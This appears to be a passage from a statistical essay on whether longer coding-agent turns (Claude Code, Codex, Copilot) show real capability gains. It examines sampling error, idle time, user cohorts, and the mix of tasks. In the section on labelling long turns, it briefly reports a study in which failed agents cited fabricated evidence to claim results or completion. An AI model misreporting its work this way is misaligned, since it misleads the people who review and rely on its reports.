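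How much it matters that the analyst could choose the best of ten percentiles depends on the sampling error. If the two values come from separate samples with an error of 5.4% each, a rise by a factor of 1.8 is nearly eight standard errors, and that choice could not plausibly produce it. If the error is 24% each, the same rise is only 1.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a change at least that large about one time in twelve, even if the analyst had looked at just one percentile.

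An analyst's choice of dates can also affect the trend. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart runs from September 2025 to February 2026 and includes the decline after mid-January, so Anthropic did not cut the series off at its peak. The increase from 25 minutes to the later value of about 42 is a factor of 1.7, close to the 1.8 at the peak. The starting date is harder to assess because the chart doesn't cover the summer of 2025. If the percentile was higher then, the autumn rise would be partly a recovery.

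When the data are noisy, choosing the start and end dates freely can produce a large apparent rise. Among fifteen weekly values with no trend and an independent error of 5.4% each, the highest is typically about 20% above the lowest. With an error of 24%, it is about 2.3 times the lowest. Independent errors would make the values jump up and down, so a steady climb like Anthropic's is some evidence of a real change. That evidence is weaker because the same heavy users appear week after week, and a few people starting and finishing large projects can make the percentile rise and fall slowly.

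In Jellyfish Research's chart by model, the 99.9th percentile for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rose from a lower level in mid-March to above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April. The reported rise would be far larger if the data ended at the peak than if it ended in late April.

The seven-day rolling average in Anthropic's chart is a reasonable way to remove weekday-weekend differences, and it can't create a rise that lasts three months. But it makes the curve smoother than the daily data, because consecutive points share six of their seven days. A sudden jump would appear as a week-long climb. If Anthropic averaged seven daily percentiles, as the caption suggests, a day with few runs counts as much as a day with many, even though its percentile is less certain.

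Checking a percentile repeatedly also gives its interval more chances to miss the true value. Lu and Oh (2026), in *CAQ*, simulated a team that follows a 90th percentile as data arrive. They counted a run as a failure if the interval missed the true value at any point, and the target was a failure rate of at most 5%. An interval that accounted for clustering but was suitable only for a single look failed in 32% to 38% of runs. An interval built for repeated looks but not for clustering failed in 45% of runs when clustering was strongest, although each user contributed only 5 to 15 observations. Their own method, which accounts for both, failed in less than 4%. A team that watches a dashboard and writes a report once the line has risen runs the same kind of risk.

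### What to fix in advance and what to publish

A company can answer most of these objections by choosing the unit, dates, smoothing and a few cut-offs, such as 10, 25 and 60 minutes, before it looks at new data. It should then publish the share of turns above each cut-off and all the percentiles, including those that did not move.

The intervals should come from resampling users with the bootstrap, a procedure Liu and colleagues explain. For the 500 developers, an analyst draws 500 names at random with replacement, so some developers appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst calculates the 99.9th percentile of all the turns from the developers drawn, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the results estimates the sampling error. With the same power-law tail, a draw with eight of the heavy users would give about 32 minutes, and a draw with three would give about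 19. To compare two dates, the analyst should keep each developer's turns from both dates together, since many developers appear in both.

AI companies already use such methods. Johnston and colleagues resample users to get intervals for the kinds of tasks people give Codex. In its June study, Anthropic clustered standard errors by user in one analysis and based the intervals in another on distinct accounts. The caption of the February chart of turn durations mentions no interval.

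New data would also address the suspicion that Anthropic picked the cut-off to suit its results, because Anthropic published its choice of the 99.9th percentile in February 2026, before it had results from later months. Continuing the same series, with the same definition of a turn, would have been a fair test of the trend, but the June study did not do so.

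## Checking what the longest runs consist of

A 45-minute turn might be 45 minutes of programming, or 5 minutes of programming and a 40-minute wait for tests to finish. So even when a percentile of turn duration has risen by much more than its sampling error, the agents in the longest turns may have done no more work than before.

### The parts of a turn

An agent spends a turn generating text, running tools and waiting. The text includes the model's reasoning, its commands and its messages to the user. Tools carry out the commands, for instance by opening a file, compiling a program or running its tests. Waiting is harder to see in a log because it usually happens inside a tool call. A command that spends 20 minutes waiting for a remote server and one that spends 20 minutes computing both appear as a 20-minute tool call.

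*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Washington, separates the time agents spend generating text from the time they spend running tools. It uses logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now gives figures for a larger set of logs, in which the median request, or turn, took 26 seconds and the mean request 3.7 minutes. Tools took up about 61% of the time within requests and generation about 38%. In the paper, the shares were 60% and 41%, which add up to more than 100% because tools sometimes run while the model is generating.

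These are shares of total time, so long requests affect them most. In half of all requests, tools ran for no more than 0.3 seconds, so an ordinary request is almost entirely generation. According to SyFI TraceLab, calls of more than a minute were only 3.4% of all calls but took 83.6% of tool time. Since tools took 61% of the time within requests, these calls took roughly half of it (51%). The estimate is rough because the project adds up the durations of calls that ran in parallel.

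These slow calls include one that starts a subagent and another that asks the user a question and waits for the answer. If the user takes an hour to answer, the log can show an hour of tool time. Time spent waiting for a user to approve a command can count as tool time too. Codex logs also record how long each command itself ran, and Zhu and colleagues found that about 19% of Codex's tool time fell outside those running times. They suspect that the longest stretches of this extra time come from waiting for approval.

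*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, analysed a week of records from Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The records are from June 2026 and cover 95 million turns by 3.2 million users. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, while the mean was 396 seconds, slightly above the 90th percentile. In single-turn sessions that used tools, generation took up a median of 88% of the time.

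The Copilot figure describes a typical session, while TraceLab's shares describe total time, so the two may not conflict. The Copilot averages suggest a smaller difference. Turns average 7.6 tool calls, at an average of 16.7 seconds each, which comes to about two minutes, or roughly a third of the average turn. When a group of Copilot's tool calls took over 30 seconds, the model generated nothing for 95% of that time. At the 95th percentile, failed terminal commands took 48 times as long as successful ones.

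The shares also depend on the equipment. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, point out that the same application can look limited by its model if the model is slow, or by its tools if the machine running them is slow. Suppose a turn consists of 5 minutes of generation and four runs of a 5-minute test suite, 25 minutes in all. If the project grows until the suite takes 10 minutes, the turn will take 45 minutes, even though the same model is doing the same work.

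Some generation also goes to summarising the conversation instead of working on the task. Copilot has the model do this when the conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, and the model then continues from the summary. Liu and colleagues found that a summary took a median of 22% of the turn in which it occurred.

### What Jellyfish found in its longest turns

Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, inspected a small sample of the longest 0.1% of agent runs in its data. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing any output. A run can therefore reach the top 0.1% with very little work in it. Jellyfish does not give the sample size, so these cases don't show how common such runs are.

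Jellyfish then set aside the bot-like runs and sorted 341 of the longest feature-development sessions by the kind of feature. It attributed long sessions on user interfaces and data pipelines mainly to idle waits. Work on logins and access rights had the lowest idle ratio. Its explanations rest on the text of commits (saved sets of code changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge such changes into a project). That text describes what changed in the code, so it is weak evidence of how the agent spent its time.

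Longer turns also produced more commits and merged pull requests. Turns below the 90th percentile averaged 0.020 commits and 0.016 merged pull requests, compared with 0.404 and 0.178 for turns beyond the 99.9th. Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive, which is true per turn.

Per minute, however, the longest turns produced fewer commits and merged pull requests than the short ones. The median turn lasted about a minute and the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, so turns below the 90th percentile averaged at most about 4.1 minutes and produced at least 0.0049 commits per minute. Turns beyond the 99.9th percentile lasted at least 94 minutes and produced at most 0.0043 commits per minute. Their rate of merged pull requests was at most about half that of the short turns. These rates assume that the turns Jellyfish could link to code changes were about as long as the rest.

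An average of 0.404 commits also means that at least about 60% of the longest turns had no commit. Some of those turns may still have been useful, for instance if the agent found the cause of a fault that someone fixed later.

### Why improvements can shorten turns

If 38% of a 45-minute turn is generation, the model spends 17.1 minutes generating text. At 2.5 times the speed, as in the fast mode of Opus 4.6, the same text takes 6.8 minutes, and the turn falls to about 35 minutes with no change in ability. In general, if generation takes up a share g of the turn and becomes s times as fast, the duration is multiplied by

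1 − g + g/s.

The effect depends heavily on g, which nobody has published for Claude Code's longest turns. If generation takes up two-thirds of the turn, as the Copilot averages roughly suggest, the turn falls to 27 minutes, which would undo almost all of the rise in Claude Code's 99.9th percentile. If generation takes up 15%, because most of the turn is spent running tests, the turn falls to 41 minutes.

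Agents also tend to generate tokens more slowly later in a long turn, because their input usually grows as they work. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex typically generated about 43 tokens per second when its input was 12,000 to 23,000 tokens long, and about 29 when it was near 185,000. At the lower speed, the same output takes almost 50% longer.

A more capable model can shorten turns by making fewer mistakes. Suppose each attempt at fixing a bug takes 5 minutes of generation and a 10-minute test run. A model that needs three attempts takes 45 minutes, and a better model that needs only one takes 15. About 9% of Copilot turns contained long sequences of failures and retries. These turns had a median of 36 model calls, compared with nine for the most common kind of turn, in which the agent mainly reads code. Liu and colleagues had no data on the quality of the results, so they could not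 tell how many of the retries led to a working solution.

Weaker models may also spend a long time on work they cannot complete. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through the command line, found that most failed runs continued long after they could no longer succeed. It also found that agents repaired the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. A model that recognised its error sooner would have shorter turns.

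Subagents have a similar effect. If an agent splits 30 minutes of a 45-minute turn equally among three parallel subagents, the turn takes 15 + 10 = 25 minutes, although the agents together still do 45 minutes of work. The 99.9th percentile could fall from 45 minutes back to 25 because the product had become better at dividing up work.

*Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reports that subagents accounted for up to 86.5% of model calls in one commercial coding agent, 25% in another and 17.7% in Codex. A large share of calls does not necessarily save much time, since subagents can also work one after another. In Copilot, even turns with overlapping model calls had a median of only 1.15 calls running at a time.

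### Which minutes to count

Wall-clock minutes include everything between the start and end of a turn. Jellyfish also defines active minutes as those in which Claude Code sent at least one signal that it was active. For Codex, Johnston and colleagues keep gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses and remove longer ones, because the agent is often paused or waiting for the user during those longer gaps.

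The table applies the three rules to invented turns. It assumes that the agent's software sends no signal while it waits.

| Turn | Wall-clock minutes | Active minutes | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes of continuous work | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 25 minutes of work and a 3-hour wait for a build | 205 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 hours of brief checks, one every 10 minutes | 180 | 19 | 180 |
| 25 minutes of work and a 29-minute test run | 54 | 25 | 54 |
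| 25 minutes of work and a 31-minute test run | 56 | 25 | 25 |

OpenAI's rule removes the three-hour wait but keeps the three hours of brief checks, since no gap between them reaches 30 minutes. The rule also makes the recorded length jump when a gap drops below 30 minutes. If a developer speeds up a test suite from 31 minutes to 29, the recorded turn grows from 25 minutes to 54. If the rule counted the first 30 minutes of each long gap, the turn would instead go from 55 minutes to 54.

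The average session length in SyFI TraceLab depended heavily on how it counted the user's pauses between requests. The average was 7.5 hours with pauses counted in full, and 1.7 hours with at most one hour of each pause counted.

Companies also differ on when a turn ends. Jellyfish ends a turn only when a person intervenes, so a series of scheduled checks can form a single three-hour turn. Under Anthropic's definition, the same series would be 19 very short turns if Claude finished after each check. In the SyFI Trace Atlas, a request ends with the agent's last output or tool call, so if a user interrupts a test run after 40 minutes, those 40 minutes don't count.

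An analyst comparing two periods should apply the same rules to both and calculate the trend twice, once in wall-clock minutes and once in active minutes. If the 99.9th percentile nearly doubles in wall-clock minutes but stays level in active minutes, the most likely explanation is that the longest runs spent more time waiting.

### Labelling a sample of long turns

Active minutes don't measure whether the activity advanced the task, so someone has to read some of the long turns. The analyst should draw a random sample of turns over a fixed length, such as 25 minutes, from each period. Reviewers who don't know which period a turn comes from should then divide it into stretches and label each one productive, waiting, looping or scheduled. They label stretches rather than whole turns because a single turn can contain 20 minutes of programming and an hour of waiting.

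A stretch of a run counts as productive if the agent is changing the code or learning something relevant to the task, even if the attempt later fails. It counts as waiting if nothing can happen until a person or an outside process responds, and as scheduled if a timer starts the activity.

Looping is harder to define. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent makes the same tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. A program can apply this rule, but it would miss an agent that keeps rewriting a file in slightly different ways, and it would count one that checks every minute whether a build has finished.

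Other studies use broader signs of looping. *Wink* (2026), which draws on hundreds of runs that users disliked, lists three or more similar calls in a row and repeated edits to the same file. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) counts alternating between the same two calls as a loop, but exempts repeated tests of a change and commands whose output varies over time. It does not treat a long run as a defect in itself. Reviewers can use the automatic rule to find possible loops, then read them and label repeated checks on a build as waiting.

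Reviewers should also record how each turn ended, because some software stops agents that get stuck repeating themselves. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. If a product added such a rule, its longest turns could become shorter without any change in the model.

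The labels make it possible to recompute the trend on productive time. A turn with more than 25 productive minutes must also have lasted more than 25 minutes, provided that nobody adds up the parallel work of subagents. The share of all turns with more than 25 productive minutes is therefore

(share of all turns over 25 minutes) × (fraction of sampled turns with more than 25 productive minutes).

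Suppose the share of turns over 25 minutes rose from 0.1% in October to 0.3% in January, and reviewers labelled 200 of those turns from each month. If 140 of the October turns and 80 of the January turns had more than 25 productive minutes, the share of all turns with that much productive time rose from 0.07% to 0.12%. That is a factor of 1.7, compared with 3 for wall-clock time. The 95% interval for the 1.7 runs from about 1.4 to 2.1, and it would be wider if a few users supplied many of the turns. If only 47 of the January turns had more than 25 productive minutes, the January share would be about 0.07%, the same as in October.

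Productive time still does not measure success, and reviewers should not rely on the agent's own account of what it achieved. In 26% of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process*, the agent used fabricated evidence to claim results or completion.

Public data are not detailed enough for this kind of labelling. The TraceLab release omits the text of commands and results, and the Copilot records contain no tool arguments. However, Claude Code and Codex save full logs by default, as Zhu and colleagues note, so a company can label its own developers' longest turns even if the provider publishes only a percentile.

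## Separating changes in who the users are

Reviewers might confirm that Claude Code did more long stretches of productive work in January than in October, but the people who gave it that work may not have been using it in October. The 99.9th percentile of turn length can therefore rise without any user's own turns becoming longer.

### How the mix of users moves the tail

Take two invented groups. Experienced users exceed 25 minutes in 0.5% of their turns and newcomers in 0.02%, while the median turn lasts about 45 seconds in both. If experienced users supply a share w of all turns, the share of turns over 25 minutes is

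0.5% × w + 0.02% × (1 − w).

With w at one-sixth, or about 17%, this comes to 0.1%, so 25 minutes is the 99.9th percentile. For that percentile to reach 45 minutes with a tail index of 1.85 in both groups, the share over 25 minutes has to rise to about 0.3%, which requires a w of about 58%. The median stays at 45 seconds.

"Experienced" has to mean a fixed kind of person here, such as a programmer who already knew other coding agents when signing up. If newcomers learned to hand over longer jobs, the rise would be due to individuals gaining skill and trust rather than to a change in who the users are.

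Going from 17% to 58% would require experienced users to supply 6.8 times as many turns for every newcomer turn in January as in October. That could happen if the ratio of experienced users to newcomers grew by a factor of 2.3 and each experienced user started three times as many turns, all of the usual length.

The lower percentiles also limit how much a change in the mix of users can explain. If experienced users' turns are also 25 times as likely as newcomers' to exceed seven minutes, the 99th percentile rises from about 7 minutes to 13, the same 80% increase as at the 99.9th percentile. A change in the mix leaves the 99th percentile nearly unchanged only if the two groups differ mainly in their very longest turns.

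Real users differ in how much work they hand over. In its June study, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, and found that a prompt set off about 12 actions in expert sessions and about five in novice ones. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in what the sessions were about. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the actions per prompt, which compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures. The raw gap matters more for a pooled percentile, because new users bring their own tasks with them. The users' occupations were also changing, with management, sales and legal work growing fastest outside software. These figures describe typical sessions, and the groups could differ by more or less in the tail.

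### Which way growth pushes

User growth by itself would normally lower the 99.9th percentile, although louiereederson on Hacker News cited that growth as a reason to distrust the rise. If newcomers rarely hand over long jobs, as Anthropic assumes when it explains the flat median, their short turns make long turns a smaller share of the total. In the example, if newcomers had cut experienced users' share of turns from 17% to 8%, the 99.9th percentile would have fallen from 25 minutes to 19. For it to reach 45 minutes with that mix, experienced users would have to exceed 25 minutes in 3.3% of their turns, up from 0.5%.

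Growth alone therefore doesn't explain the autumn rise. A change in who the users are could still explain it if many of the people who joined in autumn assigned long jobs from their first day, if light users left, or if heavy users started a larger share of the turns. Anthropic has not published the figures that would rule these out.

An influx of new users would lower the 99.9th percentile, which fits the decline after mid-January. If the doubling of the user base between January and mid-February halved experienced users' share of turns from 58% to 29%, the 99.9th percentile would fall from 45 minutes to about 32. A fall to 50% would be enough to produce the figure Anthropic gives, about 42 minutes. For that, the new users would need to supply only 15% as many turns as the existing ones, which is plausible for people who had joined within the past few weeks. Newcomers could therefore explain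 part of the decline, and in this example all of it, but the end of the holidays is an equally good explanation.

User growth can't explain both the rise and the fall unless the people who joined in autumn were very different from those who joined in winter.

### Recalculating with a fixed mix

In practice, the mix of users and their habits probably change together. Suppose that between October and January, experienced users' share of turns rises from 17% to 30%, and the share of their turns that exceed 25 minutes rises from 0.5% to 0.94%. Among newcomers' turns, 0.02% exceed 25 minutes in both months. These invented changes also raise the 99.9th percentile of turn length from 25 to 45 minutes. An analyst can separate the effects of the two changes by combining one month's mix with the other month's habits.

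| Mix of users | Habits | Turns over 25 minutes | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | October | 0.10% | 25 min |
| January | October | 0.16% | 33 min |
| October | January | 0.17% | 34 min |
| January | January | 0.30% | 45 min |

The new habits account for 37% of the increase in long turns if the mix of users is held at October's, and 67% if it is held at January's. The figures differ because longer jobs from experienced users have a larger effect when there are more experienced users. An analyst should report both, since the data give no reason to prefer either.

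The analyst also has to define the groups without using turn length. If "experienced" meant anyone with at least one turn over 25 minutes that month, a user who began giving the agent long jobs in January would move into that group. The calculation would then count a change in that person's habits as a change in the mix of users.

### Percentiles by sign-up month

Cohort analysis, which louiereederson asked for, groups users by sign-up date and follows each group separately. A company can do this even if it doesn't know how experienced its users are, because it knows when each account signed up.

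Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, show how pooling users can hide trends within groups. They studied Reddit posts from 2007 to 2014 and grouped users by the year of their first post. The average comment became 14% shorter between 2008 and 2014. But the average comment from users who joined in 2008 became 16% longer over those years, and the average from those who joined in 2010 became 11% longer from 2010 to 2014. The overall average fell because people who joined later wrote shorter comments and there were many more of them. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when the overall trend runs opposite to the trend within the groups.

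Claude Code's flat median could be a milder case, if new users' short turns are keeping it low. Anthropic could check this by publishing the median and upper percentiles for users grouped by the month they signed up.

Splitting the data makes each percentile estimate less certain. The 2.4% error estimated earlier for 10 million turns would grow to about 8% in each of twelve equal cohorts, which is still small enough to detect an 80% rise.

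An especially useful comparison in such a table is between the first week of people who signed up in October and the first week of people who signed up in January. Neither group has any practice with Claude Code, so practice with it can't explain a longer tail in the January group. The January group may still have learned from other coding agents or from colleagues.

Another check doesn't require cohorts. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017), which collects cases of Simpson's paradox in online behaviour, describes a test that shuffles the order of a user's actions within a session. For Claude Code, an analyst could shuffle each user's turn durations among that user's turn start times, then recalculate the 99.9th percentile for every week. This removes any trend in a user's own turns but preserves the mix of users in each week. If the percentile still rises from 25 to 45 minutes,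 the changing mix of users is causing the rise, whereas a flat curve means that changes in users' own turns caused it.

### Users who quit

No one can join a cohort after its sign-up month, but its mix of users can still change as members quit. Suppose 1,000 people sign up in October and all start the same number of turns. For the 200 heavy users, 0.5% of turns last more than 25 minutes, and for the 800 light users, 0.02% do. By January, 600 light users and 20 heavy users have quit. The cohort's share of turns over 25 minutes has risen from 0.12% to 0.25%, and its 99.9th percentile has risen from 27 minutes to 41, even though the remaining users haven't changed.

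Barbosa and colleagues found this pattern in the number of posts on Reddit. The longer people had been on the site, the more they posted in an average month, because the less active people had left. When the researchers divided each cohort by how many years its members stayed, they found that people who left early had posted less from the start, and those who stayed for years posted about as much at the end as at the beginning, or slightly less.

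Quitting can also bias a trend the other way. On Reddit, people who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner, which lowered the average length, but the average still rose within each cohort. Nobody can tell in advance which way quitting would bias a trend for Claude Code, because light users may lose interest, but people with very ambitious projects may also finish them or move to a competing agent.

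The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily with experience. But the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. Such people are unusual, and may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Data on how the 750-session users behaved in their own first 50 sessions would separate trust from selection.

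Anthropic (2026) similarly finds in its March Economic Index report that people who have used Claude for longer attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. It attributes this to habits and strategies they have developed, but the same difference would appear if people who got little out of Claude stopped using it.

The usual remedy is to follow the same users over time. In the example, the analyst would calculate the October share for the 380 users still active in January. That share was already 0.25%, so the apparent rise disappears. The result applies only to users who stayed, and it can overstate the typical change if users stay because they have found more long jobs for the agent. The analyst can partly correct for this by giving extra weight to remaining users who, in October, most resembled those who later quit.

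Deciding who has quit also takes some care. Barbosa and colleagues note that people often leave an online community temporarily, and that one person can have several accounts. A developer who takes December off has not quit Claude Code. A developer who switches from a personal account to an employer's looks like one user quitting and another joining, and the apparent new user assigns long jobs from the first day.

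### Why date, sign-up date and tenure cannot be fully separated

Even complete records of the same people leave a difficulty. Three things could affect how long a user's turns are: the date, which brings new models, product updates and holidays for everyone; the sign-up date, which reflects what kind of person joined when; and tenure, the time the user has had to learn. These are tied together, because

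date = sign-up date + tenure.

Someone who signed up in October and has two months of tenure must be using the product in December. We can't find anyone with the same sign-up date and tenure who is using it on a different date.

Demographers have long struggled with this problem when studying age, period and birth cohort. An invented table of 99.9th percentiles, in minutes, shows how the problem applies to Claude Code.

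| Signed up in | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| October | | 22 | 27 | 32 |
| November | | | 24 | 29 |
| December | | | | 26 |

Every cohort gains 5 minutes a month, and each new cohort starts 2 minutes higher than the one before. At least three explanations fit all ten numbers exactly.

| Explanation | Per month of tenure | Per calendar month | Per month of later sign-up |
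|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn, and each new cohort is more ambitious | +5 | 0 | +2 |
| Models or the product improve for everyone, and each new cohort is less ambitious | 0 | +5 | −3 |
| Users learn, something improves for everyone, and the cohorts are alike | +3 | +2 | 0 |

New models contributed nothing to the rise in these percentiles if the top row is right, but they may have contributed all of it if the middle row is right. The table of percentiles shows only that the slopes for tenure and date add up to 5 minutes a month, and that the slopes for date and sign-up date add up to 2. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) gives the general rule that we can raise the slopes for tenure and sign-up date by any amount, and lower the slope for date by the same amount, without changing how well the model fits.

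Statistical software will still produce a single answer if the analyst adds a technical constraint, such as that two neighbouring cohorts are identical. Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification*, call such constraints arbitrary. The estimates are right only if the constraint is true, and the analyst can't check that from the data.

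Bends and jumps are easier to attribute than steady trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that the straight-line parts of the age, period and cohort effects depend on each other exactly, but that we can estimate departures from a straight line without any constraint. If every cohort's percentile jumped by 8 minutes in the same week and then kept climbing at the old rate, we could attribute the jump to the date. But Anthropic describes the rise in its chart as smooth, so we still can't tell which of the effects produced it.

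Weak assumptions can at least narrow the range. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) covers this approach, called bounds. In the invented table, suppose that practice never shortens the tail. The tenure effect is then at least zero, so the date can add at most 5 minutes a month. Suppose also that later cohorts are no more ambitious than earlier ones. Then the date must add at least 2 minutes a month. If both assumptions hold, things that changed for everyone add between 2 and 5 minutes a month.

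The assumption about cohorts has some support, since Barbosa and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts tend to join a community early. The assumption about practice is less certain, because Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns and new users about 5%. Experience could therefore shorten some long turns and lengthen others.

Further data can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well if they show how one of the three effects operates. Bijlsma and colleagues examine a method that measures the steps by which an effect changes the outcome. The date affects turn length only through things like the model version, which can differ between users on the same date. Suppose the share of turns that use a newer model grows by 20 percentage points a month and that, among users with the same sign-up date and tenure, the newer model adds 10 minutes to the percentile.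 If the effects add together, the date contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes a month, which matches the explanation in the bottom row of the table.

This works only if the measured steps account for the whole effect of the date. If product updates added another minute a month and nobody recorded them, the true effects would be +2 for tenure, +3 for the date and −1 for sign-up date, but the analysis would still report +3, +2 and 0. Bijlsma and colleagues think researchers are unlikely to find a complete set of steps in a realistic setting. They also warn about steps influenced by more than one of the three variables, and about outside factors that affect both the step and the result. An analysis of Claude Code could easily have both problems. Long-standing users may switch to new models sooner, and people with the hardest jobs may both choose the strongest model and have the longest turns.

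Counting tenure in sessions, as Anthropic does, also breaks the exact tie, because of two people who signed up on the same day, one may have had 50 sessions and the other 500. But the number of sessions depends on how much a person likes the product and how much work they have for it, so this measure solves the arithmetical problem but introduces the same selection problem as with the 750-session users.

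### OpenAI's comparison of three populations

Anthropic has not published turn durations by cohort. The closest 2026 usage data come from the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues, which compares people with personal accounts, people with business or enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

The study assigns each turn's running time to the person who started the turn and the day it began, then ranks people by their daily totals. It excludes batch scripts and accounts that were inactive that day.

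| | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex within four weeks | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Growth of the 99th percentile of daily running time | about 50% | about 25% | nearly 88% since 7 April |
| Codex users who never ran two turns at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Outside OpenAI, the median user continued to run Codex only intermittently while the 99th percentile rose. This resembles the Claude Code finding, where the middle of the distribution hardly changed as the tail moved. The lower percentiles grew proportionally faster than the top only among OpenAI's staff.

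The external growth is more striking than 25% or 50% suggests if many of the new users were light users. If a population grew fivefold only by adding people who barely used Codex, the new top 1% would contain as many people as the old top 5%, and the 99th percentile would drop to the old 95th. We can't apply this calculation directly because the running-time figures may cover a shorter period than the fivefold growth. Still, the rise in running times suggests that some existing users ran Codex for longer, or that a fair number of the new users were heavy users from the start. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the user base outside the company was also moving away from programmers. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among organisational users.

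Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, use would look similar wherever the same model is available, and it does not. They point instead to access to files, workers' skills, what managers expect, and whether an organisation has a way of reviewing the agent's work. This is good evidence that the surroundings matter a great deal. The contrast also fits the idea that change in the middle of the distribution is hidden in a growing, mixed population but visible in a group where nearly everyone already uses the tool.

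OpenAI's staff are not a perfectly fixed group, though. Legal and recruiting staff produced about 20% of their AI output with Codex in early April and 75% a month later, so the running-time series begins just as whole departments were switching from ChatGPT. Some of the rapid growth in the lower percentiles probably comes from people who had hardly used Codex before. The daily rankings also leave out inactive accounts, so a casual user who goes from opening Codex once a week to every day enters seven rankings a week instead of one and pulls the percentiles down on six more days.

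All of this is weak evidence about ability, because people at OpenAI routinely run several agents at once. In a given week, 28.6% of Codex users there ran five or more at the same time at some point. The 99th percentile had reached about 71 hours of agent time a day after an 88% rise, which implies about 38 hours in early April. An increase from an average of 1.6 agents running around the clock to three would produce that rise even if no turn got longer.

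Unlike many outside users, OpenAI's employees also have no limit on how much AI they use. In a later account of its own research organisation, OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, which would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days. In total, agents there were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People who paid these prices themselves might well stop an agent sooner or run fewer agents.

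The staff are also unusual in that they know the models well, share tips, and had training sessions during the months when Codex spread through the company. The Next Web pointed out that every figure also comes from the company that sells the product. The running-time percentiles don't follow the same people from one date to the next, which is a more serious problem for the question of who the users are. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the length of individual turns, in early April and in June, for the employees who were already using Codex heavily in early April.

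## Separating changes in the work, and in users' skill and trust

Longer turns can have several explanations even when a study follows the same users over time. A developer who uses Claude Code every day from October to January may spend October fixing small bugs and January building a billing system. Users may also have trusted the agent with more of their work or learned to direct it better, and the product was changing too.

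### When large jobs become more common

Suppose people give Claude Code only two kinds of task. In this invented example, 0.05% of quick edits and 2% of large builds take more than 25 minutes. If large builds make up 2.5% of turns in October, the exceedance share at 25 minutes is

0.05% × 0.975 + 2% × 0.025 ≈ 0.1%,

which makes 25 minutes the 99.9th percentile. If large builds grow to about 12.7% of turns by January, the exceedance share triples to 0.3%. With a tail index of 1.85, the 99.9th percentile is then about 45 minutes, although neither kind of task takes longer than it did in October.

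A shift this large should also lengthen the median turn a little. If almost every large build takes longer than the median turn, the median moves from the 51st percentile of quick edits to the 57th. With the task lengths from the earlier competing-risks example, it rises from 47 seconds to 58. Anthropic's median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, which is some evidence against a change in the work this large, unless new users' short turns offset the increase.

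### Reweighting January's turns to October's work

An analyst can test this explanation by giving January the same mix of work as October. Each January turn then counts as

(October share of its kind of task) / (January share of that kind).

For a million January turns, the calculation looks like this.

| Kind of task | January turns | Over 25 minutes | Weight | Weighted count over 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
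| Quick edits | 873,000 | 437 | 1.12 | 488 |
| Large builds | 127,000 | 2,540 | 0.20 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,977 | | 988 |

The weighted share is back at 0.1%, so the rise disappears. If 4% of January's large builds had taken more than 25 minutes, the weighted share would have been about 0.15%, and the analyst would need another explanation for the remaining 50% increase.

The labels should describe single turns. Johnston and colleagues found that the first turn of a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People tend to request the main job first and refinements afterwards. If an analyst labelled every turn in such a thread as a large build, builds would seem to take longer when people asked for fewer small refinements.

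The task categories used for reweighting also need to be narrow. In its June study, Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Reweighting can correct for those shifts, but not for changes within each kind of work. Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% overall, about 43% for building, and 32% for fixing. These estimates are coarse, and a more expensive task does not necessarily run longer, but the typical fix was probably a bigger job in April than in October. If bigger jobs did take longer, the extra running time would remain after reweighting and look like a change in the model or the users.

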